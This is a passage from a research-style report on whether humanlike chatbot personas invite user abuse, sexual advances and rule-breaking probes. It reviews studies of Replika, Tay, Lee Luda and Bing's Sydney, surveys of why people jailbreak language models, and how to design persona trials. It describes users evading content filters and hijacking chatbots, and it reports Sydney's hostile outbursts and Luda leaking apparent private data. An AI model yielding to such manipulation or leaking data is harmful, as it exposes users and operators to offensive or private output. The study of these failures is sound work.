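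The random assignment doesn't establish that chain, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to want company or to see Replika as human. The wish for company came first, which makes the first link more plausible. For the second link, participants rated the chatbot and its effects in the same surveys, so a pleasant conversation could have improved both ratings.

The trial also can't isolate the effect of the companion role, because it compared Replika with a word game rather than with the same chatbot presented as an assistant. It does suggest that companion apps may attract users who are more inclined to see a mind in any chatbot.

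| Possible link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A companion role makes a chatbot seem to have more of a mind | Supported by both experiments by Chen and colleagues, for videos about language models in general |
| People who want company see a companion as more human | A correlation in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano |
| Seeing more of a mind in a companion changes how much users abuse it | Not measured in either study |
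| A companion role changes abuse, sexual advances or probing | Not measured in either study |

Guingrich and Graziano may already have data that could help test the third link. They collected the Replika conversations of participants who agreed to share them, and asked for permission only at the end so that people would chat naturally. Coders could check whether abuse was rarer in the conversations of participants who had earlier rated Replika as more human. The result might understate abuse, because participants were paid and had to send in screenshots every week.

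Testing the last link would require an experiment that gives the same chatbot different roles. Comparing the number of sexual messages would be misleading, because the same message would count as ordinary use with a "partner" and as an advance with an "assistant". Researchers could instead compare how often users insult the chatbot and how often they persist after it declines, since these behaviours mean much the same in either role.

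### Adding and removing erotic features

Changes to Replika offer a rough test of whether its design caused its unwanted advances. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of reviews in December, when male avatars began to send erotic selfies too. After Italy's data protection authority intervened in early 2023, the company restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell significantly.

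This pattern suggests that the company's choices contributed to the problem. But news media began covering Replika's sexual behaviour just after the peak, which may have changed who downloaded the app and what they complained about. The underlying language model had also changed several times since 2020. The complaints concern what the chatbot did, so their decline doesn't show that users became less sexual or less abusive.

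The evidence on users' own behaviour is weaker and suggests a different effect. When Character.AI tightened its filters, some users exchanged ways to evade them, and others praised those who succeeded. Kieserman and colleagues found that Reddit users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. The researchers selected the Replika reviews because they complained of harassment, so the reviews don't show that Replika's users generally want less sexual content. Either platform could have users who want more and users who want less, which is a reason to let users choose a role and then make the chatbot keep to it.

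Removing a feature can therefore change both which messages count as boundary testing and what users do, because some users look for a way around the new rule. *Illusions of Intimacy* found that users' sexual language was rising in shared screenshots at around the time Replika restricted erotic role-play, but its trend combines several apps. Separate figures for each app would help show whether Replika users kept trying or the rise came from other apps.

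ChatGPT could have provided a better test, a before-and-after comparison, but the planned change had not happened by September 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow mature content for verified adults from that December, according to Inferse's *OpenAI Allows Mature Content on ChatGPT for Verified Adult Users Starting December* (2025). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that, after several delays, the "adult mode" had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

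In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a less humanlike version of ChatGPT, for every user under 18 that it can detect. This version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Teenagers were already using ChatGPT for companionship as well as schoolwork, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

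OpenAI could compare how the same teenagers treated ChatGPT before and after the switch to the teen version, using adults' behavior over the same months to account for other changes to the product. This still would not isolate the effect of removing romance and feelings, because the teen version made other changes too, such as adding a study mode.

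## Whether a humanlike persona invites attempts to break its rules

People who probe a chatbot usually want to find something out or get something from it, not to hurt or seduce it, so explanations for abuse may not apply to them. For example, frustration can explain why a customer swears at a chatbot that loses a booking, but not why someone spends an evening trying to make a working chatbot say something it shouldn't.

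### Four kinds of probing

Probing covers at least four activities, and a persona could plausibly affect some of them much more than others.

| What the user tries to do | How a persona could matter |
|---|---|
| Find out whether the chatbot is human | A claim to be a person raises the question, and a clear statement that it is a machine mostly settles it |
| Find out how clever it is | A humanlike manner may suggest wide abilities that users want to check |
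| Unsettle its character, for example by making it contradict itself or lose its temper | There has to be a character to unsettle |
| Obtain forbidden output | It depends on why the user wants the output |

A humanlike persona could attract people who break a chatbot's rules for entertainment without affecting those who want the forbidden material itself. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may not care about the persona, but someone who wants a funny screenshot might, because a vile remark is more surprising from a cheerful character than from a search box.

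These activities can overlap with each other and with abuse. For instance, when Jabberwacky's users called it stupid, they were often stressing that it was only a program.

### Testing what a chatbot can do

People were testing chatbots' abilities long before language models. Ten of the Jabberwacky conversations that De Angeli and Carpenter sampled began in English and then changed language, eight of them because the user suddenly switched. Only one of those users asked whether the chatbot spoke the new language. Some of the nonsense words in the log may also have been tests.

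The best figures on ordinary users come from *All Work and No Play* (Liao, Hussain and colleagues, 2018), a study of Chip, a text chatbot that answered new employees' questions about matters such as health benefits. Chip had a name and the persona of a human resources assistant. Over five to six weeks, 22% of its 337 users asked at least once what it could do, and 27% made an off-topic request, such as asking for a joke or the meaning of life. Questions about what Chip could do made up 1.8% of the 6,004 messages, and off-topic requests made up 3.2%.

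Chit-chat, feedback and other conversational remarks made up 36% of all messages, and this share stayed fairly steady throughout the study. The researchers concluded that people didn't make these remarks just because Chip was new. But total use fell after the first two weeks, and the share would also have stayed steady if people lost interest in playing with Chip as quickly as they ran out of work questions.

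Among the 115 people who answered a survey, those who asked more often about Chip's abilities tended to be less satisfied with its answers. Those who asked how Chip was, or what it liked, tended to enjoy chatting with it more. The statistical method does not test whether these links could be due to chance, but they suggest two different motives. "What can you do?" may be a practical question from someone the chatbot has not helped, while "What do you like?" is more likely to be playful. A chatbot with more personality would probably invite more of the playful questions, and a clear list of Chip's functions might reduce the practical ones.

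Playful testing can be unfriendly. In *The unfriendly user*, De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry (2001) studied transcripts and a focus group about Alice, a chatbot designed to make people attribute human qualities to it. They concluded that such explicit humanlikeness could provoke strong negative reactions. They did not compare Alice with a plainer version, so the study can't show whether one would have provoked fewer negative reactions.

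### Why people attack language models

ChatGPT attracted a great deal of playful testing even though it had no human name, face or gender. *Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2024) examined 372 randomly chosen posts from ChatGPT's Reddit forum, all from before 10 January 2023. Of these, 201 (54%) were about playful interactions, which the study sorted into six types, including "challenging" and "tricking". Only 47 were about practical uses such as writing or programming, and the rest described neither kind of use.

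People are more likely to post a funny exchange than a corrected cover letter, so the 54% figure doesn't measure how much ChatGPT use was playful. The researchers also chose a period that favoured play, because OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions on 9 January. Still, the posts show that a chatbot doesn't need a humanlike persona to attract people who want to challenge or trick it.

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people about why they try to make language models misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They started with the most active participants in online discussions of how to do it. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time.

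The researchers described how common each motive was in deliberately vague terms, with "most" meaning more than 14 people, "many" 7 to 13 and "some" 4 to 6. Most did it for fun, and curiosity about what the models could do was another major motive. Many were concerned about harm. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Many mentioned social credit, such as attention for a clever post, and some did it professionally.

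A humanlike persona seems most likely to matter to people who try to break a chatbot's rules for fun or status, since a strong character can make the attempt more entertaining and give them something better to post. It should matter less to people motivated by safety concerns or pay, who have reason to choose models that are powerful or widely used. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes similar professional motives among researchers who study such attacks, including fixing vulnerabilities and checking models against the European Union's AI Act.

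The interviewees' metaphors also give little sign that they saw themselves as attacking a person. They most often described the model as a fortress with walls to get around, and next most often as an object to push in some direction. Only a few described it as a captive or servant. If attackers were mainly asserting their superiority over a humanlike machine, as De Angeli and Carpenter suggested abusers do, more of the interviewees should have described it that way. But they were mostly discussing plain assistants, and might have described a chatbot with a strong character differently.

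The sample also leaves out people who keep their methods secret. All the interviewees said they meant no harm, but they would have been unlikely to admit to a crime. The study is therefore good evidence about enthusiasts who share their results, but not about fraudsters or people seeking dangerous instructions.

Conversation logs are another reason to doubt that a humanlike persona is the main cause of attempts to break a chatbot's rules. In the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, the models had technical names, and attempts to coerce them were most common in opening messages. Users who tried this in their first message had not seen a humanlike name or reply, so many probably planned it beforehand.

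### Tay

People often cite three public failures as warnings about humanlike chatbots. The earliest was Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016, according to its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Tay had a cheeky persona but introduced itself as an AI, so users didn't need to expose it as a machine.

Microsoft meant its chatbot Tay to learn from the people who talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

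Publicity and weak safeguards explain much of what happened with Tay. Message boards gave pranksters an easy way to recruit others, and Tay's design let them change what it posted in public. Its persona may have made the prank funnier, but a plain chatbot that publicly repeated users' slogans could have attracted the same people.

### Lee Luda

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, according to Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021). Luda played a female student, and its developers had based its style on some 100 billion messages between couples, as Lee reported. On 11 January 2021, the company announced that it was suspending the service. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes the chatbot as "effectively hijacked by users".

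The evidence about what users did is better for Luda than for Tay. For *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), Cho, Kim and colleagues collected 639 conversations that users had posted to a Korean forum between 1 and 8 January 2021. They used each screenshot and its title to judge what the user was testing.

| Apparent purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
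| No test | 314 | 49% |
| Technical ability, such as memory or handling of typos | 114 | 18% |
| Opinions on controversial social issues | 72 | 11% |
| Dating it as a game, or making it submissive | 64 | 10% |
| Reaction to hate speech or sexual harassment | 54 | 8% |
| Private information | 21 | 3% |

About half of the conversations involved some kind of test, most commonly of technical ability. Asking for controversial opinions and asking for private information, the two purposes closest to seeking forbidden output, together made up 15%. The dating and "taming" games are the clearest sign that the persona mattered, since they depend on treating the chatbot as a woman or at least as a character.

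These figures are approximate, because agreement between the coders was only moderate (a kappa of 0.60) and users chose which conversations to post. The researchers also stopped collecting just before trolls flooded the forum, so later posts may have contained more hostile tests. Luda had the same persona before and after the trolls arrived, so the persona alone can't explain the timing, which suggests that publicity was a cause. The persona could still have helped attract them once they had heard of Luda.

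When users chatted with Luda as a friend or partner, they were seldom testing it. Cho and colleagues suggest that people who see a chatbot as a close companion apply the norms of human conversation to it. A humanlike persona might then discourage some users from probing while encouraging others to play taming games. But people who set out to test a chatbot are less likely to chat with it as a friend anyway, so the pattern doesn't show that friendliness prevents testing.

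Some of Luda's failures happened without any probing. In several conversations it raised controversial subjects first, and it sometimes answered everyday questions with what looked like private information. A report in the AI Incident Database describes a public debate over whether to blame the users or Scatter Lab, the company behind Luda. The former head of a ride-sharing company blamed Scatter Lab for releasing the service without adequate safeguards.

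### Sydney

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to selected testers in early February 2023. The company presented it as a search assistant, but it became better known by its internal code name, Sydney. Fortune (2023) described an exchange, first reported by the Washington Post, in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that the user was a journalist. According to GeekWire, the columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his encounter with the chatbot's "split personality" unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep.

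Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, that users could provoke such replies in sessions of 15 or more questions. It said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft expected most people never to see this behaviour, because it took a lot of prompting. It also thanked users for testing the service's limits, some in two-hour sessions.

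Here, as with Cleverbot, users' messages may have produced the humanlike behaviour, rather than the other way round. Karami and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Emotional prompts drew empathetic replies from language models, while technical ones mostly drew statements about the models' limits. After journalists published Sydney's outbursts, other people may have tried to bring out the same character, but Microsoft did not say how many tried.

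Microsoft later limited conversations to six turns and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones. The limit removed the long sessions in which outbursts tended to occur, so any drop in outbursts afterward would not show that fewer people wanted to provoke them.

### Why these cases can't settle the question

All three chatbots were new, widely discussed and poorly protected, and all three seemed humanlike in some way, so the cases can't show which of these factors was responsible. The cases are also famous because the chatbots went wrong. A humanlike chatbot that users barely probed, or one that resisted thousands of attempts, would not have made the news.

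ChatGPT was also new and famous but had a much plainer persona, and people still tried to trick it. Inie and colleagues note that public reports of failures appeared within hours whenever a major technology company released a new language model. This suggests that novelty and publicity are enough to attract probing without a humanlike persona. Such a persona could still attract more, but nobody knows how many more people would have probed ChatGPT if it had been given a human name and claimed to have moods.

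Chip, a human resources chatbot on an employer's own messaging system, is a different kind of comparison because it had a human-sounding role but little publicity. Its users asked about its abilities and requested jokes, but the published categories don't include attempts to make it break its rules. Such attempts would also have been risky, because the employer might have been able to see who made them.

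### More attempts or more successes

Tay, Luda and Sydney became notorious for what they said, but what a chatbot says depends on the chatbot as well as its users. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. In this invented example, a company gives each of three personas to 10,000 users, and no user attempts more than one attack.

| Persona | Users who try to break the rules | Share who succeed | Successes |
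|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Humanlike A | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Humanlike B | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Both humanlike personas double the number of successful attempts to break the rules, but only A attracts more attempts than the plain persona. B breaks its rules more often when users try to make it. A company that counted only harmful replies could not distinguish the two cases, even though B needs better safeguards and A may need a different character.

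Studies of whether a persona makes a model easier to persuade measure how often attacks succeed. They usually use the same set of attacks on each version of a model. This is a sensible way to compare resistance, but because the number of attempts is fixed in advance, the results can't show whether a humanlike persona leads more people to try.

People who want attention share their successful attempts, and others may copy them. A persona whose rules are easy to break could therefore attract more attempts over time, even if nobody was tempted to try at first. This would affect a count of attempts from the first few days after launch less than a count for the whole year.

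No published study appears to have varied a language model's persona and counted how many real users then tried to break its rules. The closest is *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), in which other language models played the users. The chatbots used "I" slightly more often with simulated users instructed to be sceptical and challenging than with those seeking support. But the challenging users were told to question advice, not to break rules, and the researchers decided in advance which users would be adversarial. The experiment therefore measures how difficult users affect a chatbot's persona, not whether the persona affects how many users try to break its rules.

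## Setting and testing how humanlike an assistant should be

Existing research can't tell a company how its own customers will treat a new persona, but the company can use it to make predictions and then test them. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. State what the assistant is for.
2. List its humanlike cues, including those in its replies to errors and insults.
3. Keep the cues that serve the purpose, and drop any that the law forbids.
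4. Predict how each remaining cue will affect verbal abuse, sexual advances and probing.
5. Run a trial of any cue that has a likely benefit and an uncertain cost.
6. Monitor users' behaviour after release.

### From purpose to a list of cues

Suppose a broadband company wants an assistant that explains bills and fixes faults. Many customers will already be annoyed because their connection is down. They need the assistant to ask clear questions and tell them honestly when it can't help, but they don't need it to have a favourite film. A favourite film might be useful in an app for practising French, because customers there are paying for conversation.

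The list of cues should come from real replies as well as design documents, since language models produce humanlike behaviour that nobody chose. The company could read a few hundred replies, including replies to complaints and sexual remarks, and note every phrase that suggests a person. Its list might begin like this:

| Possible cue | Use to the customer | Predicted effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
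| A woman's name and portrait | Little | More sexual advances | Use a product name |
| Saying "I" | Makes replies easier to read | Probably little | Keep |
| A calm, practical tone after errors | Gets the fault fixed sooner | Less abuse | Keep |
| Repeated apologies | Little | More abuse | Apologise once, then move on |
| Saying "that hurts me" when insulted | None | Unknown, but may amuse people who want a reaction | Drop |
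| Jokes and small talk | May make a long repair more pleasant | More playful probing, unknown effect on abuse | Test |

Experiments or logs, mostly from older chatbots, support the predictions about tone, apologies and women's names, but the one about "that hurts me" is a guess. The company should write down its predictions before the trial, because almost any result can seem obvious afterwards.

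Dropping a cue that doesn't help customers doesn't require a trial. In this example, only the small talk has both a plausible benefit and an uncertain downside.

### Benefits and other costs

Removing every humanlike cue might make a chatbot less appealing to users. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which such cues increased satisfaction, trust and people's intention to use a chatbot. They also describe Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text chatbots, which found a small positive effect on users' attitudes, trust and behaviour. The size of the effect depended on the type of cue and the task. Because a small average can include some cues that help a lot and others that do harm, it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular persona.

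Some humanlike cues may be unpopular. For *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), a language model wrote 2,240 conversations. In each one, the chatbot either showed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond, or served as a comparison. The researchers showed the conversations to 628 people in the United States and then to 3,646 people in four countries. In both experiments, the companionship behaviours made people like and trust the chatbot less. In the larger one, they also made it seem less humanlike.

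These participants were reading someone else's conversation, and a remark that seems cloying in a transcript may be welcome to a person who is upset. But the result is a good reason to measure perceived humanness in a trial rather than assume that a warmer chatbot will seem more human.

The risks of humanlike design extend well beyond abuse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) groups 21 concerns about treating AI as human into five categories: people's beliefs, their emotions, their control over their own decisions, moral norms, and society and its institutions. Misplaced trust and emotional dependence are two of the concerns most relevant to an assistant. Ferrario and colleagues point out that companies may profit from the extra engagement while users bear much of the harm.

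Trust can help or harm customers, depending on whether the assistant's answers are right. Suppose the broadband assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. With the plain persona, customers accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With the chatty persona, they accept 94% and 60%. A survey would show that trust had increased, but customers would be accepting 32 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones. The company can detect this only by testing people on questions it knows the answers to.

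Dependence is a smaller risk for a broadband assistant than for a general assistant that people use every day. A company that offers a general assistant could track how many users turn to it for companionship and whether those users say they are seeing less of other people.

### What developers say about persona

The leading developers have explained how they want their assistants to present themselves, mostly for reasons unrelated to abuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (thezvi) quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. So the broadband company could give Claude a different name, but it couldn't have Claude pose as a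 human employee.

Anthropic doesn't ask Claude to present itself as a mere tool either. The company says it doesn't fully understand what Claude is, and it calls Claude "it" in "a special sense, reflecting the new kind of entity that Claude is", as quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic also wants Claude to feel free to set boundaries when people insult or persistently abuse it. The company explains such wishes instead of only listing rules because it thinks a model needs to understand the reasons to use good judgement in unfamiliar situations, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*.

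OpenAI's Model Spec combines general values with explicit rules for how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI published the document because people need clear expectations of AI systems and something concrete to examine and question. Under versions from 2025, the assistant should neither claim nor deny with confidence that it is conscious, and should not raise the subject itself.

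In *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) criticise another of OpenAI's rules, which forbids the assistant from being gratuitously abusive "unless explicitly instructed to do so". They worry that users could invoke the exception through role-play. The exception also makes abuse harder to count, since a user who insults ChatGPT may have asked it to trade insults.

In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, urged developers to go further and build assistants that present themselves only as AI and show as few signs of consciousness as possible. He argued that companies would soon be able to build AI that seems conscious, and that they shouldn't. His main worry was that many people would believe such AI was conscious and campaign for AI rights. He called work on model welfare premature and dangerous, because he saw no evidence that current models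 are conscious and thought such work would feed people's delusions and dependence.

Anthropic and Suleyman agree that an assistant should admit to being an AI, but they disagree about what to do while its moral status is uncertain. Anthropic thinks precautions that take little effort are worth taking in case Claude has interests, while Suleyman thinks the precautions themselves mislead people. This dispute raises a practical question that a trial could test, though a trial couldn't settle the dispute itself. A company could compare two replies that claim no feelings, "I won't continue if you keep insulting me" and one that returns to the task without comment, and see which leads to fewer insults.

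### Legal duties in California and China

In some places, the law already rules out certain cues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines to include any AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot doesn't have to be sold as a companion to qualify, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. If a reasonable person could mistake a covered chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is not human.

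On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July. From then on, operators that allow children to use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from doing any of the following with a child, as set out in the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026):

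- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising the child excessively.

An operator whose companion chatbot answers a child's insult with "that hurts me" could therefore be breaking the law. The rule may affect adults too, because an operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone. Operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Renaming a chatbot probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but turning it from an assistant into a "friend" might.

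The broadband assistant would probably be exempt, since Eichen and Leong report that California excludes customer service bots. Under the California Legislature's *SB 243*, a smart speaker is exempt only if it neither sustains a relationship across conversations nor produces replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A company could therefore lose this exemption by making its speaker more humanlike.

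China's rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties. Providers may not excessively indulge users of any age or make them emotionally dependent. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and, every two hours during continuous use, remind them how long they have been chatting. They also need a safety assessment before launch. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

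China's AI companion rules exempt customer service and work assistants that don't provide continuing emotional interaction. It isn't clear where such interaction begins, and large companies have been cautious. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the country's two biggest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas that users had built but kept their general assistants. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to a separate companion app. The companies thus separated the companion role from the assistant role instead of making one assistant slightly less humanlike.

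Both sets of rules regulate providers, and neither was written to protect chatbots from users. Their effect on abuse is unknown, but they reduce the number of personas worth testing.

### How many users a trial needs

The broadband company now wants to know whether small talk makes more customers abusive. If 10% of customers abuse the plain assistant at least once in a month, how many people does it need to detect a rise to 12%? For two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

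n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of abuse. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference if the personas made none. With 0.842, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (its power).

With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956. Multiplying it by 2.802² and dividing by 0.02² gives about 3,840 people per group, or 7,680 in all. Smaller differences require much larger groups because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, the company would need about 14,750 people per group.

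Many published experiments had 100 people or fewer per group. With 100 per group, a trial can reliably detect an increase in the rate of a behavior from 10% only if the rate reaches about 25%. Its chance of detecting an increase to 12% is about 7%, only slightly above the 5% chance of a false alarm.

Even when a small trial finds a significant difference, its estimate is likely to be much too large. If ten of 100 people abused the plain assistant, at least 20 of 100 would have to abuse the chatty one for the difference to be significant. If the true rise were two percentage points, the result could then be significant only if the trial overestimated the rise as at least ten points.

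A test that finds no significant difference may also be too small to rule out a large one. If exactly ten people in each group of 100 were abusive, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of eight percentage points to a rise of eight. This interval is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data. With 4,000 people per group, and abuse rates of 10% without small talk and 10.5% with it, the interval would run from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.8. The company could then be fairly confident that small talk doesn't add two points. It should decide in advance how large a rise in abuse it would accept in return for happier customers.

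Rarer behaviour requires a larger trial. If 1% of users make sexual advances, detecting a rise to 1.2% would take about 42,700 people per group, although 3,840 would be enough to detect a doubling to 2%. Correcting for testing three outcomes (verbal abuse, sexual advances and probing) raises the number needed to detect the rise in verbal abuse from 3,840 to about 5,120 per group.

### Running the trial

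The company should randomise by user, so that each customer always gets the same persona. If it randomised by conversation, a customer might get jokes on Monday and none on Tuesday, and an insult on Tuesday could be a reaction to the change or to something that annoyed them on Monday. If several people share an account, the company should assign one persona to the account.

The two groups should differ in one cue only. In this case, both assistants would have the same name and the same way of handling insults, and only one would make small talk. If the company wants to test a human name as well, it can use four groups:

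| | Product name | Human name |
|---|---|---|
| No small talk | 1,920 users | 1,920 users |
| Small talk | 1,920 users | 1,920 users |

Each cue still varies separately. The company can compare the 3,840 people who got small talk with the 3,840 who did not, and regroup the same people to compare the two names. Testing both cues this way takes no more people than testing one. But finding out whether small talk matters more with a human name takes about four times as many people, even if that extra effect is as large as the effect of small talk itself.

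The company also needs to measure how often each assistant makes errors, because new instructions can change its accuracy as well as its tone. In the invented results below, 30% of customers who encounter an error become abusive, compared with 5% of those who don't, whichever persona the assistant has.

| | Plain | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Met an error | 800 (20%) | 1,120 (28%) |
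| Abusive after an error | 240 | 336 |
| Abusive without an error | 160 | 144 |
| Abusive in total | 400 (10%) | 480 (12%) |

The small talk has increased abuse, but only by making the assistant less reliable. Perhaps it distracts customers from describing the fault. The company should fix the errors and rerun the trial before it drops the small talk. If error rates had been equal and abuse had still risen, friendliness would be a more likely cause.

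Evaluators should count verbal abuse and sexual advances separately because a persona can reduce one while increasing the other. If small talk cut the share of users who insult the assistant from 10% to 9% but raised the share who proposition it from 1% to 2%, and nobody did both, the combined rate would be 11% with or without small talk. Coders should work without knowing which persona a user had, as far as the transcript allows.

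Customers may also react unusually to a persona just because it is new. Regular customers may complain about any change, and others may play with the new persona for a few days. The company can reduce these effects by enrolling new customers, who never used the old persona, and following them for several weeks. It should then compare abuse in each customer's first week with abuse in later weeks. If small talk increases abuse by four points in the first week but not at all by the fifth, the first-week result would overstate the long-term effect.

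Both groups should use the same version of the model throughout. McGlynn and colleagues warn that training on users' conversations can reinforce abusive content. If the company retrained each assistant on its own conversations during the trial, users could change the persona being tested.

### How a trial can mislead

Even a well-designed trial can produce a convincing wrong answer.

| What the company sees | What may have happened | How it shows |
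|---|---|---|
| More users flagged as abusive | Customers swear in a friendly way, and the classifier counts it | More of the flags are false in one group than in the other |
| Fewer reports of abuse from staff | The assistant passes fewer chats to staff | Abuse in the full logs has not fallen |
| Less abuse among people who finish a chat | Annoyed customers leave early | One group has more abandoned chats |
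| More abusive users | Small talk makes chats longer | Rates are equal over the first five messages |
| No difference in the trial, but more abuse after launch | The persona attracts different customers | Abuse also rises among new customers who get the old persona |

A trial of friendliness can mislead if the classifier mistakes friendly swearing for abuse. Suppose that 400 customers in each group of 4,000 are abusive, and the classifier catches them all. It also flags 40 customers who swear cheerfully at the plain assistant and 120 who do so with the chatty one. The company would see abuse rates of 11% and 13%, a statistically significant difference, even though the small talk had provoked no additional abuse. Reading a sample of flagged conversations would reveal the mistake if the company calculated accuracy separately for each group, because 91% of the flags would be correct in the plain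 group but only 77% in the chatty group.

Reports can mislead in the opposite direction, because a company may learn about abuse mainly from employees who take over difficult chats. Suppose 400 customers abuse a plain assistant and another 400 abuse a chatty one. If the plain assistant passes half of those customers to staff and the chatty one passes a quarter, staff will report 200 cases for the first and 100 for the second, even though the amount of abuse is the same. McGlynn and colleagues found that some chatbot companies don't actively look for violations of their own policies. A low number of reports from such a company would be even less informative.

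A trial among existing customers can't show whom a persona will attract after launch. To find out, the company could keep giving the plain persona to a random 5% of new customers as a comparison group. Suppose abuse rises from 10% before launch to 13% among new customers with the chatty persona. If it is also about 13% in the comparison group, the likely explanation is that different kinds of people are joining, perhaps because the advertisements featured the assistant's jokes. If it is still 10% in the comparison group, the chatty persona itself is probably provoking the extra abuse.

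The company should keep the comparison group when it updates its model, because an update can change the assistant's tone even if nobody edits the persona. Customers' language changes too, so someone should regularly read samples of flagged and unflagged messages from each group. The samples need to include unflagged messages because any new kinds of abuse that the classifier misses will be among them.
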